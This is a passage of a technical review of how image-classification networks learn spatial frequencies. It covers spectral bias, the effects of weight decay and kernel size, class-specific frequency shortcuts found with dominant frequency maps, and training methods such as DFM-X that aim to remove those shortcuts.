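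The blurred model was also more likely to name an object by its shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. So in a large, recent model, the frequencies that a mild blur removes still pull the answers away from those that people give. It is less clear how much of the rise in error consistency this explains, because part of the rise may come from blurring having moved the model's overall accuracy closer to the human level. Two classifiers can make all their mistakes on the same images only if they make the same number of mistakes.

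## Why do networks learn high-frequency features?

The simplest explanation is that high-frequency features help predict the label. A network can lower its loss by using any pattern that does so, whether or not a person would notice it. Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2019, noting that even if people choose the label from the low-frequency component alone, the high-frequency component may also correlate with it.

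Learning high-frequency features such as fur texture is different from overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training images, such as the noise in one photograph, that don't help it classify new images. Fur texture does recur in new photographs of cats. Yin's networks correctly classified about half of the ImageNet test images from fine detail alone, so at least some high-frequency patterns generalize. High frequencies also contain the grain of individual photographs, so a network can learn general patterns from them and overfit to them at the same time.

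Usefulness doesn't fully explain why networks learn high-frequency features, though. When Jo and Bengio retrained a network on CIFAR-10 without high frequencies, it lost less than 2 points of accuracy. If a network can classify almost as well without this faint detail, we still need to know why and when networks learn to use it.

### True labels and shuffled labels

To study the order in which networks learn features, Wang and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, one with the true labels and one with randomly shuffled labels that it could only memorise. The network with shuffled labels needed 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to reach a training accuracy similar to what the other reached in 100. Throughout training, they also tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training images.

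After one epoch, the network with true labels classified about 40% of the *r* = 4 images correctly. The group concluded that this network learned low frequencies first and gradually added high ones. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing that helped it classify the *r* = 4 images, and the group concluded that it favored neither band.

The second conclusion is weaker than the first. The curves cover only low-pass images. They show that the memorised answers failed without fine detail, but a memorised answer might fail after any large change to the picture. Testing the network on high-pass images, or on images with randomly chosen coefficients missing, would show whether it treated the two bands alike.

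Wang's group argued that networks learn low-frequency patterns before high-frequency ones because low-frequency patterns generalize better to ordinary images. They conjectured that these patterns generalize better because people labeled the images by eye. But low frequencies are also much stronger than high ones, and that alone could produce the same order.

### Two meanings of frequency

Many papers attribute the order in which networks learn frequencies to spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest. This is partly because rapidly varying curves have steep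 slopes, which need large weights, and training increases weights only gradually.

Frequency here describes the function that the network computes, and is easy to confuse with image frequency. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call it response frequency, meaning how quickly the output changes as the pixel values change. A classifier can use high image frequencies and still have a low response frequency, or the reverse. For example, a classifier might multiply an image by a fine checkerboard and add up the products. It uses the highest image frequency there is, but its response frequency is very low because its output rises in a straight line as that pattern gets stronger in the image. Another classifier might answer "yes" when the average brightness, rounded to a whole number, is even. It uses only the zero-frequency coefficient of the image, but its response frequency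 is high because its answer flips each time the rounded brightness changes by one.

To test for spectral bias on real images, Xu and colleagues replaced each image's label with the average label of images with similar pixel values. These averages were the slowly varying part of the labelling, and the remainder was the quickly varying part. Several networks, including the 16-layer VGG16, fitted the slow part first on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. This is good evidence about response frequency, which is how quickly the output varies as the image changes, but it doesn't show which image frequencies the networks used. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) treats the two kinds of frequency as versions of one principle and cites Wang's paper for the image version.

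How quickly a network learns a frequency depends on that frequency's contrast. A 12-cycle wave is typically one-twelfth as strong as a one-cycle wave, so a network needs a slope twelve times as steep to get the same change in output from it, and a steeper slope takes longer to learn.

Linear regression shows the size of the effect. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, give the standard result for gradient descent starting from zero. If the waves in the training images are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on wave *f* after training time *t* is

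$$w_f(t)=\left(1-e^{-c\,\tau_f t}\right)w_f^{*}$$

where τ<sub>f</sub> is the variance of that wave across the training images, *c* is a constant and *w*<sub>f</sub><sup>*</sup> is the weight that fits the data best. The 12-cycle wave has 1/144 of the variance of the one-cycle wave, so its weight takes 144 times as long to get equally close to its final value. Real networks are not linear, but *Spectral methods* (2026) describes a similar rule for some deep networks, derived from an approximation called the neural tangent kernel: they learn patterns with large eigenvalues (roughly, strong patterns) quickly and the others slowly.

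### Strong signals and useful signals

If strength sets the order of learning, a network should learn strong low frequencies first even when they are useless. Lin, Gao and Sang tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) by measuring how much the loss responded to each frequency band of the input at each epoch. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the loss was most sensitive to low frequencies at first, then to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and for the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose mostly in the first 15 epochs, so the long period of learning fine detail improved it little.

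They then built new training images by combining the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from another class, and labeled each image with the class of its high-frequency part. The network still started with low frequencies, but it began using high ones much earlier than usual. After training, it correctly classified 64.2% of ordinary test images from their high-frequency components alone (*r* = 12), compared with 15.9% for a normally trained network. From the low-frequency components alone, it scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing, compared with 81.5% for the normally trained network.

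In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used filters to strengthen the high frequencies in CIFAR-10. They made one version with the same filters for every class and another with different filters for each class. Both versions had the same target spectrum, and in the first three epochs both networks' responses followed the spectrum of the images. After training, the network with class-specific filters scored 68.2% on matching high-pass images at *r* = 12, compared with 15.5% for the one with shared filters and 27.2% for an ordinary network.

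These experiments suggest that a signal's strength largely determines how early a network learns it, and that a consistent link with the label determines whether the network ends up using it. However, the class-specific filters made the high band depend on the label, so the 68.2% result shows that networks will use such a signal, but not that ordinary photographs contain one. Networks also may not always learn stronger signals first, since on some synthetic images they start with whichever band best distinguishes the classes.

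A network can also rely on low frequencies when higher ones would be more useful. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks where fine texture matters most, such as recognising fabrics and microscope images of tissue. Their networks depended mainly on a few low frequencies. Removing those frequencies from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, compared with only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The low frequencies in these tasks mostly carried shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn and somewhat predictive. Vision transformers and a small convolutional network gave similar results, so this bias is not specific to one architecture.

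These results count against the strongest form of the simplest account. Training rewards useful patterns, but a strong pattern that is moderately useful can keep a network from learning a faint one that is more useful.

The newest theory suggests that strong waves also help a network learn more complicated patterns. Edges depend on how the phases (the angles of the Fourier coefficients) line up. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then swapped the phases between the two classes in the test images. Early in training, the swap made little difference because the network was using only the sizes of the coefficients. Later in training, the swap lowered its performance.

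Ricci and colleagues also proved that when all waves are equally strong, a single artificial neuron needs on the order of *N*³ examples to learn a difference that lies only in the phases. Here *N* is the number of pixels, so *N*³ is about a billion for a greyscale CIFAR-10 picture. They calculate that with a spectrum like that of natural images, the number of examples grows only slightly faster than *N*, but they have not fully proved this. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes. Learning started later when they made all waves equally strong, and sooner when they gave every image the same natural spectrum, even though that spectrum carried no information about the class. In the theory, a natural spectrum speeds up learning more when the wave that carries the difference is stronger, which in photographs favours low frequencies.

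### What weight decay does

Faint waves would only be learned late if strength affected nothing but speed. Godfrey and colleagues give a reason why a network might never fully learn them. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Their argument starts from the convolution theorem: sliding a kernel over an image multiplies each wave in the image by a number. A linear convolutional network therefore acts on each wave separately. With a single layer, one output and uncorrelated waves, the weight that minimises the loss plus the penalty is

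$$w_f=\frac{\tau_f}{\tau_f+\lambda}\,w_f^{*}$$

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose λ equals the variance of a wave with 6 cycles per image. Under the inverse-square law, a one-cycle wave then keeps 97% of its best-fitting weight, the 6-cycle wave keeps 50% and a 12-cycle wave keeps 20%.

Depth should strengthen the effect. In a network of *L* layers, the total weight on a wave is a product of *L* factors. For a total weight *w*, the sum of the squares of these factors is smallest when each has size |*w*|<sup>1/L</sup>, which gives a sum of *L*|*w*|<sup>2/L</sup>. As *L* grows, this sum becomes nearly as large for a small weight as for a large one, so the network can keep the total over all waves smaller by using a few waves heavily and dropping the others.

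The group derived three predictions. A network's sensitivity to each frequency should follow the frequency spectrum of its training images, and the match should get closer with more depth and with more weight decay. They measured sensitivity as the change in the network's output when they added a faint wave of a single frequency to the input image. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, Imagenette, or high-pass filtered copies of either dataset.

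Simple networks with kernels as large as the image behaved as predicted. Standard VGG networks trained on ordinary images were generally most sensitive to low frequencies, and filtering the training images shifted their sensitivity towards higher frequencies, but the effect of depth was less clear. Contrary to the predictions, networks trained on high-pass images remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images did not contain. The predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. This is a serious limit because much of the evidence on high frequencies comes from ResNets, which have these connections.

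The formula also allows high sensitivity to faint waves. If every wave correlated equally well with the label, the best-fitting weight *w*<sub>f</sub><sup>*</sup> would be larger for fainter waves, in proportion to 1/√τ<sub>f</sub>. Sensitivity would then rise with frequency until τ<sub>f</sub> fell to λ, and drop after that. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) reports this pattern in networks trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Their sensitivity increased with frequency, except that they ignored frequencies with very little power. Godfrey's predictions had also failed for this kind of training, so sensitivity depends on the training objective as well as the images.

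A more recent experiment gives some support to the prediction about weight decay. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the high-frequency energy in their first-layer kernels. This energy grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. But weight decay shrinks all weights, so the smaller increase could reflect general shrinkage rather than a selective loss of high frequencies. Lu also found that the network with weight decay was over 6% more accurate on blurred images, which is better evidence that it depended less on fine detail.

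### What small kernels do

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) argues that the architecture itself favours high frequencies. The argument relies on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis: a pattern confined to a small space must spread over many frequencies. A kernel three pixels wide covers only about a tenth of a wave that spans a CIFAR-10 image, so it can't single out that wave as a kernel the width of the image can. Each layer multiplies the strength of each wave again, so stacking small kernels can increase the difference.

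The group trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Smaller kernels led to a larger share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights, and this difference grew with more layers. To test whether this affected what the networks could learn, the group hid a faint pattern for each class in one ring of the spectrum, in both the training and test images. Without a hidden pattern, these types of linear network had an accuracy of roughly 35% to 41%. The table gives the accuracy of the networks with three hidden layers.

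| Type of linear network | Pattern in low frequencies | Pattern in middle frequencies | Pattern in high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional, image-sized kernels | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small kernels, different at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All four types of network found the low-frequency pattern, but only the ordinary convolutional network made full use of the high-frequency one. To do so, a network needed small kernels and had to use the same kernels at every position.

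This is the clearest evidence that architecture matters, but it comes from linear networks and an artificial signal. The uncertainty principle also doesn't show that small kernels favor high frequencies in particular. It rules out small kernels that pass only a narrow band, but a small kernel can still blur an image, which weakens its high frequencies. And Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, where the high frequencies hold nothing useful. Small kernels seem to make high-frequency information easier to learn when the images contain it. They are not necessary for learning it, since the vision transformers that Bensaid and colleagues tested lack small kernels and still kept much of their accuracy on high-pass images.

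Convolution can also have the opposite effect. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) analyses a linear network with one image-sized kernel followed by an output layer. How much the network uses a wave is the product of a kernel weight and an output weight. Both weights start near zero, and each grows faster when the other is larger and when the wave is strong in the differences between the classes' average images. The weights for the strongest waves therefore grow fastest, and once they have reduced the error, little remains to make the other weights grow. The network ends up using only the dominant frequencies of each difference.

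Linear theories like these do not account for how networks learn textures such as fur. Hairs lie in different places in each photograph of a cat, so they largely cancel out when the photographs are averaged. A linear network therefore has almost no way to learn fur as a texture, but a real network can detect a hair anywhere in the image and count the detections.

### Batch normalisation, Mixup and batch size

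Common training methods may also affect how much fine detail a network learns. Wang and colleagues compared several in 2019 by plotting accuracy on filtered images during training. Most of their conclusions are conjectures based on these curves.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, using their mean and spread over each batch of training images. The network that used it learned more from both the low- and high-frequency bands, and the group suggested that rescaling brings faint high-frequency signals up to the level of strong ones. They tested this by training on low-pass images only. Batch normalisation did not always improve accuracy on these images, and it helped less as the cutoff radius shrank and the images kept fewer frequencies. This fits the hypothesis, though any method has less room to improve accuracy when images contain few frequencies.

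Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Wang's group concluded from their curves that networks trained this way capture much more high-frequency information, but Lin and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 do not support this. On high-pass images, Mixup raised accuracy from 41.0% to 42.4% at *r* = 8 but lowered it from 15.9% to 13.4% at *r* = 12. It helped more on low-pass images at *r* = 12, raising accuracy from 81.5% to 85.4%.

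Batch size is the number of images a network processes before each update to its weights. In Wang's curves, larger batches coincided with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy and less dependence on high frequencies. The group explained this by proposing that larger batches favour patterns shared by many images, which they took to be low-frequency. They did not test this explanation separately.

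### Separating the explanations

The explanations based on the images and on the architecture could both be true, but they imply different results for networks trained on images in which all frequencies are equally strong. If networks learn low frequencies first because those frequencies are strong, this order should disappear in every type of network. If small shared kernels favour high frequencies, networks with such kernels should learn high frequencies first, while fully connected networks should show no preference.

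None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Ricci's group made the waves equally strong but measured how fast the network learned, not which frequencies it used. Ortega Caro's group varied the architecture and the band that held the signal, but used photographs with their natural spectrum. A decisive test would equalise the spectrum, put the same amount of label information in each band, and train otherwise similar networks with small kernels, large kernels and no convolution. Repeating it with and without weight decay would also test Godfrey's account. With every wave equally strong, weight decay should shrink all the weights by the same factor and leave no preference for any band.

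## What are frequency shortcuts, and which classes depend on them?

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to assign images to a particular class. The frequencies may be low, high or a mixture, and they may carry a texture, shape or colour that anyone can see, such as a zebra's stripes, so a shortcut is not the same as invisible detail. Each shortcut is specific to one class, whereas the filtering experiments above mostly averaged over all classes. A network could lose little overall accuracy when high frequencies are removed and still rely almost entirely on them to recognise zebras.

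A shortcut is an easy cue that a network uses instead of learning what the object looks like. In one well-known dataset, for example, a network could recognise horses by a source tag on the photographs, but this cue fails when a photograph of a horse has no tag. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, proposed looking for less obvious cues by removing frequencies from images, and found that the cues were often textures. Shunxin Wang, who led this work at the University of Twente, is not the Wang of the 2019 study of high-frequency components.

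### The most distinctive class comes first

To find out what draws a network to particular frequencies, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, built four artificial datasets of 32-pixel images. They divided the spectrum into four bands, from lowest to highest, and made each image by adding up at least eight randomly chosen waves. Low frequencies were more likely to be among them, as in photographs. Each dataset had a different special band and the same four classes:

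| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| C0 | The three other bands, plus a fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves |
| C1 | The three other bands |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | The special band only |

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and followed its first 500 training steps. They scored each class by F1, which combines the share of the class's images that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. C3 generally scored highest in all four datasets, even when its images contained only the highest frequencies, and C0 came next. C3 also scored highest in three other convolutional networks. The researchers concluded that a classifier first learns whatever separates the classes most easily, which may be in any part of the spectrum.

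The result for the highest band has another possible explanation. C3 is the only class in that dataset without low frequencies, so a network could identify it by their absence. The experiment shows that the network learns the class with the most unusual spectrum first, but not that it learns to use high frequencies before low ones.

The researchers then removed two of the four bands from the test images. Accuracy on C0 hardly changed, although half of its special pattern was gone. In two of the tests, accuracy on C2 changed by only one percentage point, even though its images normally contain all four bands. The researchers took the networks' reliance on only part of the available evidence as a sign of shortcuts, but a network probably doesn't need more to classify images this simple.

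### Comparing the spectra of real classes

For photographs, the group used ImageNet-10, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, including zebra, Siamese cat, hummingbird and container ship. They compared the average strength of every wave in one class with its average strength in each of the others:

$$D_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\text{sign}\big(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big)$$

Here *E*<sub>c</sub>(*u*,*v*) is the average size of the Fourier coefficient at frequency (*u*,*v*) in class *c*. With ten classes, *D* ranges from −9, where the wave is weaker in class *c* than in all nine others, to 9, where it is stronger than in all nine.

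Images of zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies. Hummingbird images were weak across almost the whole spectrum, perhaps because their backgrounds tend to be blurred. Images of Siamese cats were strong in low frequencies, and those of container ships were strong in the waves that form horizontal and vertical lines.

These differences seemed to matter early in training. During the first 1,200 steps, the group tested networks on low-pass and high-pass images. Zebras stood out for precision (the answer "zebra" was usually right) and hummingbirds for recall (the networks found most of them). The hummingbird result is less convincing. Filtering removes energy from every image, making them all more like hummingbirds, and a network that often answers "hummingbird" will have high recall for that class even if it can't recognize hummingbirds. Zebra's high precision is harder to explain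 this way.

The measure also records only which class is stronger, so a tiny difference scores the same as a tenfold one. Wang and colleagues (2023) warn against using the measure to predict which class a network will learn first.

### Dominant frequency maps

A class can have an unusual spectrum that a network ignores. To find out which frequencies a trained network uses, the researchers took images of one class, deleted a single frequency from all three colour channels and recorded how much the loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency, restoring each one before deleting the next. Then they ranked the frequencies by the rise in loss and kept the top 5%, which would be about 2,500 of the 50,176 coefficients in a 224-pixel image. These form a dominant frequency map, a mask that lets those frequencies through and blocks the rest. Their 2022 method had deleted frequencies without restoring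 them, so its results depended heavily on the order of deletion.

Next, they applied the map to every test image from all ten classes. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. They identified a shortcut when both rates were high.

On unfiltered images, the ResNet-18 recognised 96% of zebras and mistook one of the 450 other images for a zebra. When the images contained only the zebra frequencies, it recognised 80% of zebras (40 out of 50) and mistook 53 of the other images (12%) for zebras. The table gives some results for this and other networks.

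| Network | Map | Own class recognised | Other images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 80% | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | Wagon | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix training | Container ship | 88% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 54% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
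| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |

The group concluded that neither larger networks nor standard training tricks reliably prevent shortcuts. Stylised training replaces the textures of the training images, usually with those of paintings, to make a network rely on shape. It removed the zebra shortcut, as the network recognised only 6% of zebras from their map, but it created a shortcut for Siamese cats that the group describes as based on shape. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of distorted copies of each image, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. AutoAugment, another set of image distortions, weakened both the zebra and container ship shortcuts. The deeper ResNet-50 recognised only 16% of zebras from their map but had a shortcut for airliners that the ResNet-18 lacked.

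Which classes appear to have shortcuts also depends on the size of the map. With the top 1% of frequencies, VGG16 recognised 76% of oxen and called 36% of other images "ox". It recognised only 22% of oxen with the top 5%, and 10% with the top 10%. Since adding more of the frequencies that matter to the network made it worse at finding oxen, the high score at 1% probably reflects how VGG16 reacts to very sparse images more than how it recognises oxen. Its recognition of container ships instead rose from 6% with the smallest map to 82% with the largest.

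### Horses and fishing vessels

If a network depends on a shortcut, it should fail on new images that lack the cue and do well on those that have it. To test this, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 700 pictures in seven styles, including paintings, sketches, sculptures and toys, and in ten new classes, each matched to one of the original ten. Horses replaced zebras because they have a similar shape but no stripes, and "zebra" counted as the correct answer. Fishing vessels replaced container ships because their textures are similar.

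The ResNet-18 labelled only 2 of the 70 horses "zebra" (2.9%), the answer counted as correct. Its average accuracy over all ten classes was 36.7%, and it scored 42.9% on fishing vessels. The group concluded that the zebra shortcut had kept the network from learning the animal's shape, and that the ship shortcut had given a false impression of good generalisation.

The other networks in the same experiment fit this account poorly. The network with stylised training had no zebra shortcut by the map test, but it labelled none of the horses "zebra". The AugMix network and the ResNet-50 had weak zebra shortcuts at most, and labelled 2.9% and 5.7% of the horses "zebra", respectively. Stripes also distinguish zebras from horses, so a network that doesn't label a horse "zebra" is not obviously wrong, particularly when "ox" is among the other answers.

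The results for fishing vessels have the same problem. The network with stylised training had the largest advantage over its own average (64.3% against 48.7%), although it had recognised only 6% of container ships from their map. The AugMix network had a much stronger ship shortcut but scored just 1.8 points above its average. The ResNet-18 did better on fire trucks (61.4%) than on fishing vessels, even though the group had found no shortcut for trucks. These comparisons give little support to the idea that the map test predicts which classes will generalise.

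The researchers also gave a network an image of a person in zebra-print clothes, which it labelled "zebra" with high confidence. This is simpler and better evidence that stripes were enough for the network to choose that label, but it doesn't show that the network had learned nothing else about zebras.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Testing one frequency at a time is slow. With 1,000 classes and 50,176 frequencies, ImageNet would need about 50 million tests, each on a whole set of images. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that this would take 8,500 hours, almost a year. They replaced it with a hierarchical search, which works from coarse blocks of the spectrum to fine ones:

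1. Divide the spectrum into large blocks and form candidate sets of blocks.
2. For each candidate set, filter the images of one class so that only those blocks remain, and measure how well the network classifies them.
3. Keep the frequencies that work best and discard the rest.
4. Divide what remains into smaller blocks and repeat, until only a small set of frequencies is left.

This lowered the estimated time to 220 hours, or about nine days, because one test can rule out a large part of the spectrum.

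The hierarchical search also finds frequencies that matter jointly. Suppose a network can recognise a wire mesh from either a wave of 40 cycles per image or one of 80 cycles. Deleting one wave leaves the loss unchanged, so the one-at-a-time method ranks both near the bottom, even though the network would fail if both were deleted. The hierarchical search tests sets of frequencies together, so any set that contains either wave does well. It may still discard a large block that contains a few useful frequencies. The set it finds works, but it may not be the smallest or the only one that does.

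The most striking class was "window screen", the fine mesh that keeps insects out. The network recognised 94% of window screens from the class's selected frequencies alone, compared with 66% from whole images. The filter may help by removing the background behind the mesh. Alternatively, a sparse filter reduces *any* photograph to a few overlapping sets of stripes, which the network may classify as window screen. The false positive rate would help to distinguish these explanations, but in this study the group dropped false positives and defined shortcuts by true positives alone. The number of shortcut classes therefore depends on the threshold chosen for true positives.

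The group then compared classes with and without shortcuts on other versions of ImageNet. Shortcut classes did better on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, but worse on artistic renditions. The researchers argue that this is because most shortcuts correspond to textures. Corrupted photographs largely keep an object's texture, but cartoons and sculptures of it usually don't. This comparison is more persuasive than the one with horses and fishing vessels, because if shortcut classes were simply easier, we would expect them to do better on both kinds of image.

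Shortcut classes also kept higher accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 4/255. This fits the group's explanation of the corruption results. A change of at most 4 steps per pixel leaves most of a strong texture in place, so a network that depends on that texture can still detect it. The result may seem surprising if adversarial perturbations work by exploiting reliance on a few frequencies.

This may not show that shortcuts protect a class. FGSM is a much weaker attack than PGD, so a gap between classes under FGSM might disappear under PGD.

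The other problem is that the classes differ in more than their shortcuts. A class with a regular, distinctive texture may be easy to separate from the other 999, so its score starts with a larger lead that an attack has to overcome. A fairer test would compare classes with similar accuracy on clean images and similar leads for the right answer. Another useful test would be to add a shortcut to a class deliberately and attack the network before and after.

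### Does a mask show what a network uses?

If a network can recognise a zebra from a few frequencies, those frequencies are sufficient, but the network may not need them when it has the full image, because it might also be able to use the zebra's outline.

The 2023 method gives some evidence that classifiers need particular frequencies, because it ranks each frequency by how much deleting it from an otherwise intact image harms classification. But the harm also depends on the frequency's strength, since deleting a stronger one changes the image more. The top 1% of frequencies were mostly those of horizontal and vertical lines, which are strong in many photographs, partly because the Fourier transform treats the mismatch between opposite borders of an image as a sharp edge. A more direct test of reliance would be to delete all the frequencies in the map from an intact image and compare the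 loss of accuracy with that from deleting other frequencies of equal total power.

Another difficulty is that a mask chosen from thousands because it makes a network predict "zebra" may work because of a quirk of that network. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar search over pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. For each CIFAR-10 image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved the network's prediction and blanked out the rest. Networks classified these images as accurately as whole ones, and on average with slightly more confidence, but they were much less accurate on the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

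But the chosen pixels worked poorly for other networks. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own selections correctly, while a second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of them correctly. Two other types of network got 29.2% and 27.5% right. So most of what made these selections work was specific to one trained network.

Dominant frequency maps are less likely to reflect such quirks, because one map has to work for a whole class. The search can also fail, as it did for wagons, where the ResNet-18 recognised none from the wagon map. Wang and colleagues (2023) also tested whether the maps work for another network. They gave a vision transformer, ViT-B, images filtered with maps from the ResNet-18 that had stylised training. ViT-B recognised 82% of Siamese cats, with 22% false positives, which suggests that the cat frequencies are informative for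 more than one network.

ViT-B also recognised 92% of container ships, with 25% false positives, and the group took both results as evidence that shortcuts transfer. But the ResNet-18 used to make the ship map had recognised only 6% of ships from it, so there was no ship shortcut to transfer. The ship result shows only that ViT-B can do well, for unknown reasons, on a map that is no use to the network it came from.

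False positives matter because a network that answered "zebra" to every damaged image would otherwise get a perfect score on the zebra map. This network wrongly answered "zebra" for 53 of 450 images, so it didn't give that answer every time, but only 40 of its 93 "zebra" answers were right. With the Siamese cat map after stylised training, the network labelled 246 other images as cats, and only 49 of its 295 "cat" answers were right.

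A high false positive rate could mean that the network treats these frequencies as a sign of the class, whatever else the image contains. It could also mean that the network tends to give this answer when an image is badly damaged. On the new paintings, sketches and toys, the network classified 74% of the other images as "Siamese cat" when the cat map was applied, which looks like a default answer. Testing random masks of the same size, and maps from other classes, would help to separate the two explanations, but the 2023 tables include neither control. If random masks led to as many "Siamese cat" answers, the particular frequencies in the map would not matter.

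A low false positive rate is also ambiguous. With the Siamese cat map, the ResNet-18 recognised as many Siamese cat images as it did zebra images with the zebra map, but produced only a third as many false positives. By the group's rule, the zebra map is the clearer shortcut because it produces more false positives. But the cat map is the better example if the aim is to find small sets of frequencies that identify a class.

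Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, took the opposite approach and removed one kind of cue from whole images. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture but largely preserved edges. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training method kept 62%.

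So a texture may be enough for a network to recognise a class even if the network mostly depends on other cues. The 80% figure is limited because the filter removed only about half of the high-frequency energy. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the pictures with high confidence, so they may have contained several good cues. An average over 16 categories could also hide a few that depend almost entirely on texture. A drawback of shuffling is that it adds sharp false edges between the pieces.

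Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) added artificial frequency patterns to medical images. They found that a network overfitted to a pattern when the pattern's frequencies matched those the network already tended to learn. This tendency differed between networks first trained on everyday photographs and those first trained on medical images, and it generally persisted through further training. A similar test could show how often dominant frequency maps find a planted shortcut.

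### Shortcuts in low frequencies

The ImageNet shortcuts are mostly textures, but in tasks where texture is the right cue, the shortcut can be the coarse shading. Şirin and colleagues found that their networks classified fabrics and tissue better without a few low frequencies. They say a low-frequency shortcut exists when a network's accuracy depends mainly on a few low frequencies and removing these from the training and test images raises accuracy on ordinary test images. Unlike the Twente group's definition, theirs applies to a whole task rather than a single class. It is also stricter in one way, because it requires showing that the network would do better without the shortcut.

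The researchers grouped frequencies into diagonals of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. They removed one diagonal at a time from the test images to see how much each contributed. For photographs of ground surfaces such as leaves and grass, removing the lowest diagonal lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 28%. When they shrank the images from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56, the drop grew to 41% and then 47%. Shrinking discards the finest texture, so a larger share of what remains is in the low frequencies.

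This dependence made the networks fragile. Fog changes mainly the low frequencies, and adding it to the test images lowered accuracy by as much as 70%. Networks trained and tested without the lowest frequencies did up to 40% better in fog. On everyday photographs with a background absent from training, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one case and 4% in another.

Relying heavily on a few frequencies can also be useful. Networks that classified galaxies and satellite photographs also depended mainly on low frequencies, but removing those frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, so by the group's definition these tasks have no low-frequency shortcut. Accuracy on corrupted images still rose by up to 3% to 7%, which shows that a cue that helps on ordinary images can reduce accuracy on corrupted ones.

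Removing the lowest frequencies from the images of ground surfaces affected large pretrained networks differently. DINOv2's ordinary accuracy rose by 1.5%, the larger DINOv3's hardly changed at first, and CLIP's fell sharply. The researchers attribute CLIP's drop to its training on captions, which tend to describe objects broadly. But they trained only a final linear layer, so part of the drop may have occurred because the filtered images differ from those CLIP was pretrained on.

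Pretraining on the right kind of image helped, but removing low frequencies was still a useful and simpler remedy. On microscope images of tissue, it raised a ResNet-50's score from 84% to 88%, while Hibou-L, a specialist network more than ten times as large, reached 90%.

### Training shortcuts away

If a network learns a shortcut because certain frequencies occur mostly in one class, giving those frequencies to other classes should make them less useful. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, turned this idea into a training method, also called DFM-X. In each pass through the training set, it picks some of the images at random and filters each with the dominant frequency map of a different class:

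$$\hat{x}^{\,i}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x^i)\odot M^k\big),\qquad i\neq k$$

Here *x*<sup>i</sup> is an image of class *i*, *M*<sup>k</sup> is the map of class *k*, and ⊙ multiplies the coefficients one by one. The filtered image keeps its original label. A truck image reduced to the frequencies that the network uses for cats is still labeled "truck", so the presence of those frequencies no longer indicates "cat".

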